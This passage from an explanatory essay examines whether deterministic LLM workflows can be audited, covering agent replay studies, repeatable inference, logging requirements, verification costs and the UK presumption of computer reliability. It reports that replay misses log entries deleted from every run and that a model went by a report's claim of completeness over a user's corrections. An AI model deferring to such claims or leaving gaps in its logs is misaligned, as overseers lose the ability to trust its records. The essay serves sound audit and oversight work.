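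A validated program can start giving wrong answers when its input data changes. If next year's table has a renamed column, the wildlife program stops with an error. If the table reports costs in thousands of dollars, the program runs normally and returns totals a thousand times too small. Pawlak and colleagues point out that nothing in such a result reveals the change. Somebody can find and fix the error only if they suspect it.

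Pawlak and colleagues take more care with bank statements. A model writes an extraction program from one sample statement, and the program then handles every later statement with the same layout. Software checks that the stated value of each holding equals its quantity times its price. In their anonymised sample, 1,250 units at €102.35 should be worth €127,937.50. A person then compares the sum of the holdings with the total printed on the statement. Both checks use figures from the source, so they can catch a misread number that rerunning the program would only repeat. Pawlak and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors the checks miss.

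### What the tests of Compiled AI measured

Trooskens and colleagues tested their design on two tasks. In the simpler one, the system had to turn each of 400 plain-language requests into a call to the right function with the right values. The generated workflows gave identical output on every run, while a model that answered each request directly did so 95 percent of the time. But 16 of the 400 workflows, or 4 percent, ran without error and returned wrong values. Comparing their output with known answers stopped them before deployment. Otherwise they would have kept returning the same wrong values.

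That comparison requires known correct answers. Developers can prepare these for a set of test cases, but nobody has them for new charts as they arrive.

The other task was to extract data from 5,680 scanned invoices:

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers directly | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Fixed code calls the model for each extraction step | 80.0% | 80.4% |
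| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |

Putting fixed code around the model did not change the accuracy of key fields such as the invoice number, date and total. It improved accuracy on line items and more than halved the typical processing time, which are good reasons to use it.

The last row is the clearest evidence that a deterministic system can still be inaccurate. The system in that row uses no model, so every output is repeatable and an auditor can trace it to the pattern that produced it, but about four in five key fields are wrong.

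Trooskens and colleagues admit that schema checks catch structural errors but can't detect "semantic hallucination", their term for an invented value in a valid form. They recommend monitoring the extracted values after deployment, and say they haven't studied how these values might drift over time. In their drug-approval code, the step labelled "hallucination validation" only tests whether the A1C is between 3 and 20.

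### 270 wrong decisions

Suppose an insurer uses the drug-approval workflow for 10,000 requests, 3,000 of them for patients with a diabetes diagnosis. Nobody qualifies for the drug on other grounds. The model detects a diagnosis with 98 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity, and gets all the other fields right.

| | Approved | Denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 patients with a diagnosis | 2,940 | 60 |
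| 7,000 patients without one | 210 | 6,790 |

The insurer wrongly denies 60 requests and wrongly approves 210, so 97.3 percent of its decisions are right.

If an auditor replays the rule on the stored fields, all 10,000 decisions come out the same, including the 270 wrong ones. The auditor can also trace all 3,150 approvals to the line that tests the diagnosis, but won't find a fault there or elsewhere in the code, because the code is correct.

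Rerunning the extraction too would catch only the errors that vary between runs. Someone has to read the chart summaries to find the systematic ones.

The code that Trooskens and colleagues publish would make auditing difficult. It logs only the decision and the rule's version, not the summary, the extracted values or the reason. An auditor with only this log couldn't replay the rule or check any diagnosis, although the example comes with a claim of full auditability. The code is an illustration, and a real insurer would presumably keep more. Temporal, the software that runs the workflow, also keeps a history of each run, which could supply some of the missing data for as long as the insurer retains it.

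### When the same decision hides different work

AI agents make auditing harder because they choose their own steps. An agent investigating a suspicious payment chooses which records to look up, so its conclusion depends on searches that another run might not make.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, measured how much these steps vary. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented financial cases three times. Half the cases were alerts about transactions and half were errors in financial data. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. For each case, Khatchadourian found the most common outcome and counted the runs that matched it:

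| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, requests and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33 percent, because one run always matches itself. A score of 45 percent is therefore close to the score for no agreement.

In one case, Sonnet searched in three runs for earlier repairs of a missing security identifier. One run's search wording returned nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. All three referred the problem to a person, so a log of only the decisions would show perfect agreement, even though one run had not seen the earlier cases. Many other differences between runs, such as the wording of an explanation in a request, are probably harmless, but Khatchadourian did not have experts judge which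 ones mattered.

The number of runs also affects how stable an agent looks. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that chooses one label with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.1. The chance that all of $k$ independent runs agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k,$$

which is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. A company that replays each case only three times will find its agent more consistent than one that replays it eight times, even if the agents are identical.

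A further experiment in *DFAH-Bench* shows that replay can't detect entries missing from every log. In September 2026, two small models each ran eight simple accounting cases three times, 48 runs in all, and repeated their decisions and steps exactly. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every log and, in another version, all the tool calls. Agreement between the logs stayed at 100 percent, since they all lacked the same entries. A format check accepted them too, because an empty list is a valid list. Comparing the logs with a separate record, kept by the program that runs the tools, exposed every deletion. This comparison would still miss a fault that affected both records.

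Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. Khatchadourian tested two models that decide whether to allow a banking assistant's action, block it or send it for review. Each model judged 108 situations three times, and explicit rules determined the correct answers. One model chose from a fixed list of options and gave its most common answer 98.7 percent of the time, but matched the rules only 54.5 percent of the time. The other, which wrote out its decision, was less consistent, at 93.1 percent, but much more accurate, at 82.6 percent.

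Some of these errors are mild, because "block" and "review" both stop the action. But the more consistent model also allowed 36 of 108 requests with missing evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that the rules permitted. The providers may have reused stored answers, which would make both models look more consistent than they are.

### Making the model itself deterministic

The obvious next step is to make the model repeatable as well. Developers can already set a model to choose the most probable next token every time, but this usually isn't enough. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remaining variation comes from rounding.

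Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010.$$

A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its processors add numbers. Someone else's question can therefore slightly change the token probabilities for yours. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely.

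One solution is to force the processors to add numbers in the same order for any number of requests. This can be slow. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests, and its output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when just one of them needed a repeatable answer. Their alternative generates the answer at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size, which always use the same order of addition. If the two versions differ, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and users who don't need repeatable answers can skip the recomputation.

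Commercial services mostly don't offer this kind of repeatability. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven models, each through two services. The models had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, give a reason and quote the evidence. Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days. All 14 gave varying answers to at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. In one case, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day cited different studies from the same document and reached opposite verdicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict within a day but changed one or two between the two days, which a single-day test would have missed.

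Suzuki also built a pipeline in which every stage is deterministic, from reading scanned pages to writing the verdict. It produced the same 776 assessments after interruptions, when run in a different order, and on another machine with the same type of processor. But 34 verdicts changed on a different type of processor. Repeatable inference added 18 percent to the running time in one test. Suzuki's company built the pipeline, and nobody outside it has reproduced the result yet.

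Suzuki didn't measure how often the assessments were right, and says plainly that a system can reproduce a wrong assessment exactly. A repeated answer from a deterministic model adds no evidence at all. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $R$ means that the second run repeats the first answer, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(R)}.$$

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same input, whether that answer is right or wrong, so getting the answer again doesn't change the probability that it is right.

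If a model's answers vary between runs, a second run can help find errors. Suppose a model is right in 9,700 of 10,000 cases, and a second run repeats 99 percent of the right answers but only 70 percent of the wrong ones. The two runs then disagree in 187 cases, and in 90 of these the first answer was wrong. A reviewer who read only those 187 cases, fewer than 2 percent of the total, would find 30 percent of the errors. A deterministic model gives the same answer both times, so there are no disagreements to review. Suzuki suggests creating them by changing the set-up, for example by running the model on another type of processor.

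### What fixed code is good for

None of this makes determinism useless. The rule for GLP-1 drugs has only four possible paths, so a doctor who has never written a program could read it and object that it ignores heart disease. (Generated code isn't always so easy to read. Trooskens and colleagues report an average complexity score of 23.8 for theirs, compared with 8 for code written by people. The score roughly counts the separate paths through a program.)

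Fixed code also allows regression tests, which are cases with known answers that developers rerun after every change. For example, a test could check that the rule approves a patient without diabetes who has a BMI of exactly 30 and a failed earlier treatment. If a programmer accidentally changes "30 or more" to "more than 30", the test will fail before any real patient is affected.

An auditor can also change one field and rerun the code on all 10,000 requests in moments. This would show that all 3,150 approvals depend on the diagnosis and none on the A1C, so reviewers with limited time should check the diagnoses. The auditor could run the same test on a model that made the whole decision itself, but its output might vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the changed field.

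Deterministic code also makes faults easier to locate. If the rule gives the right decision when someone enters the right values, the mistake must have happened earlier. Suzuki's pipeline applies this idea to every stage by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. When Suzuki switched processors, the hashes showed that the text was unchanged in all 294 machine-readable documents but had changed in 10 of the 43 documents with scanned pages. That narrowed the first fault down to the software that reads scans.

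Finally, corrections have predictable effects. If the insurer corrects the 270 wrong diagnoses and reruns the rule, exactly 270 decisions change. If a model whose outputs vary between runs made the decisions, some of the other 9,730 might change as well, and somebody would have to work out why. The rerun doesn't undo anything that has already happened, such as a month without the drug.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that organisations don't need every run of a model to be identical. They would let the model vary freely inside a limited part of the process, provided that a fixed check decides whether its result becomes official. The organisation sets the conditions in advance, and these can include tests, rules or a person's approval. The check should also come before any irreversible effect.

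This seems a better goal than repeatability for its own sake, but its value depends entirely on the conditions. If the drug workflow's only conditions are a valid schema and a plausible A1C, the mother's diabetes passes the check on every run. If a person must also compare the diagnosis with the quoted sentence, they will probably catch the error.

### What a log needs

To check a decision against its source, an auditor needs considerably more than a decision and a version number. For the drug workflow, a useful log would contain:

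- the chart summary exactly as the model received it, and a link to the full chart behind it
- the passage that supports each value and its position, or a note that the model found none
- the model's original answer, including failed attempts
- the model, the service that ran it, the prompt, the schema and the settings
- the final values, the version of the rule, the decision and the reason
- the name of any reviewer, what that person saw and what they changed.

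The full chart matters because the summary may be wrong, and the model's answer could still match it perfectly. The service also matters because the same model can behave differently from one service to another. In Suzuki's tests on a single day, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

Auditors need the model's original answer because the surrounding software sometimes records a decision the model didn't make. In the experiments that Khatchadourian analyses in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a program looked for one of three permitted decisions in each answer. If it found none, it recorded the last one on the list, such as "quarantine". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions, so an agent that repeatedly gave unusable answers could look perfectly consistent. Khatchadourian also notes that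 a hash can't replace the data, since it can show that a chart summary has changed but not what the summary contained.

A log should also keep facts separate from judgements about them. When Pawlak and colleagues developed their programs for extracting data from bank statements, they sent the model a report on each run along with the user's corrections. If the report included a statement that the extraction was complete, the model tended to go by that statement even when the user had found a mistake. The reports now list what the program extracted but not whether it is correct.

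### What checking costs

Qian and Ge divide the cost of verification into three parts. Representation cost is the effort of putting an output into a form that someone can check. Checking cost is the time and computing power that the checks take. Trust cost is the effort of finding out how reliable the checks are.

For the insurer, representation cost includes extracting and storing the passages, maintaining the software that does so, and protecting the log, which would now hold medical details about 10,000 people, perhaps for many years.

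The checking cost depends on the kind of error. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to compare a diagnosis with a highlighted sentence and five minutes to read a whole summary:

| What the reviewer checks | Time | Wrong decisions among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,150 approvals, highlighted sentence only | 17.5 hours | 210 |
| All 6,850 denials, whole summary | 571 hours | 60 |
| A random 300 denials, whole summary | 25 hours | 2 or 3 |

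The approvals are quick to check because each one should have a sentence that supports it. A denial means the model found no diagnosis, so there is nothing to highlight and the reviewer has to read everything. Evidence spans therefore make invented facts much easier to find than missing ones. Under these assumptions, the insurer could find most of its wrong approvals in about two working days, while finding the patients it wrongly refused would take one person more than three months.

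Relying on the reviewers carries some risk because they also make mistakes. To measure how often, the insurer could plant false diagnoses among the approvals, as in the tests of human reviewers described earlier, and count how many the reviewers miss. Someone has to prepare these cases and keep them out of the real records.

Qian and Ge advise against adding the three costs together unless the auditors agree in advance how to convert one into another. They also want auditors to declare beforehand what counts as evidence and how much risk they will tolerate. Otherwise two people can call a record "verified" and mean different things. The insurer, for example, should decide whether a line in last year's approval counts as evidence of diabetes.

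The paper's main concern is that the system under audit usually produces the evidence for its own audit, so a record can look easy to check without being any more accurate. The paper proposes tests with planted flaws and clean controls to measure this, but it is a research agenda and reports no measured costs.

### Computer evidence in law

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for challenging this presumption is low in principle. If a challenge succeeds, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it is reliable.

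The presumption helped cause one of the worst miscarriages of justice in modern English history. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed false shortfalls at local branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run these branches, on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act to quash such convictions.

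A system can be auditable by the organisation that owns it but not by people accused on the basis of its output. Horizon was ordinary software with no language model in it. The subpostmasters could see the shortfalls on their screens, but they had no access to the code or to the Post Office's records of known faults.

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. An amendment proposed by Baroness Chakrabarti, printed in the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* papers, would have restored a 1984 rule that Parliament repealed in 1999. It would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that the minister Lord Stockwood spoke of work to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion". The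 presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when peers debated a redrafted amendment. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Conservative Lord Keen cites the Post Office scandal and the growing use of AI as reasons to remove the presumption.

Removing the presumption might not be enough for records that a model has filled in. An insurer could show a court that its code worked correctly without showing that a patient has diabetes. It would also need to present the model's error rates on similar documents, or simply the passage from the chart.

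Some regulators have treated determinism as a safeguard in itself. Suzuki notes that a draft EU rule on drug manufacturing would allow only models with deterministic output in critical uses and would exclude language models. The group drafting the rule has since discussed allowing generative models depending on their risk.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suzuki gives 2028 as the year these duties begin to apply to medical devices that need third-party assessment. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act's general logging rule doesn't expressly require them to include the source passage for each extracted value. A company could probably comply with a log that lets an auditor trace every decision to a field but not tell whether the field's value is correct.
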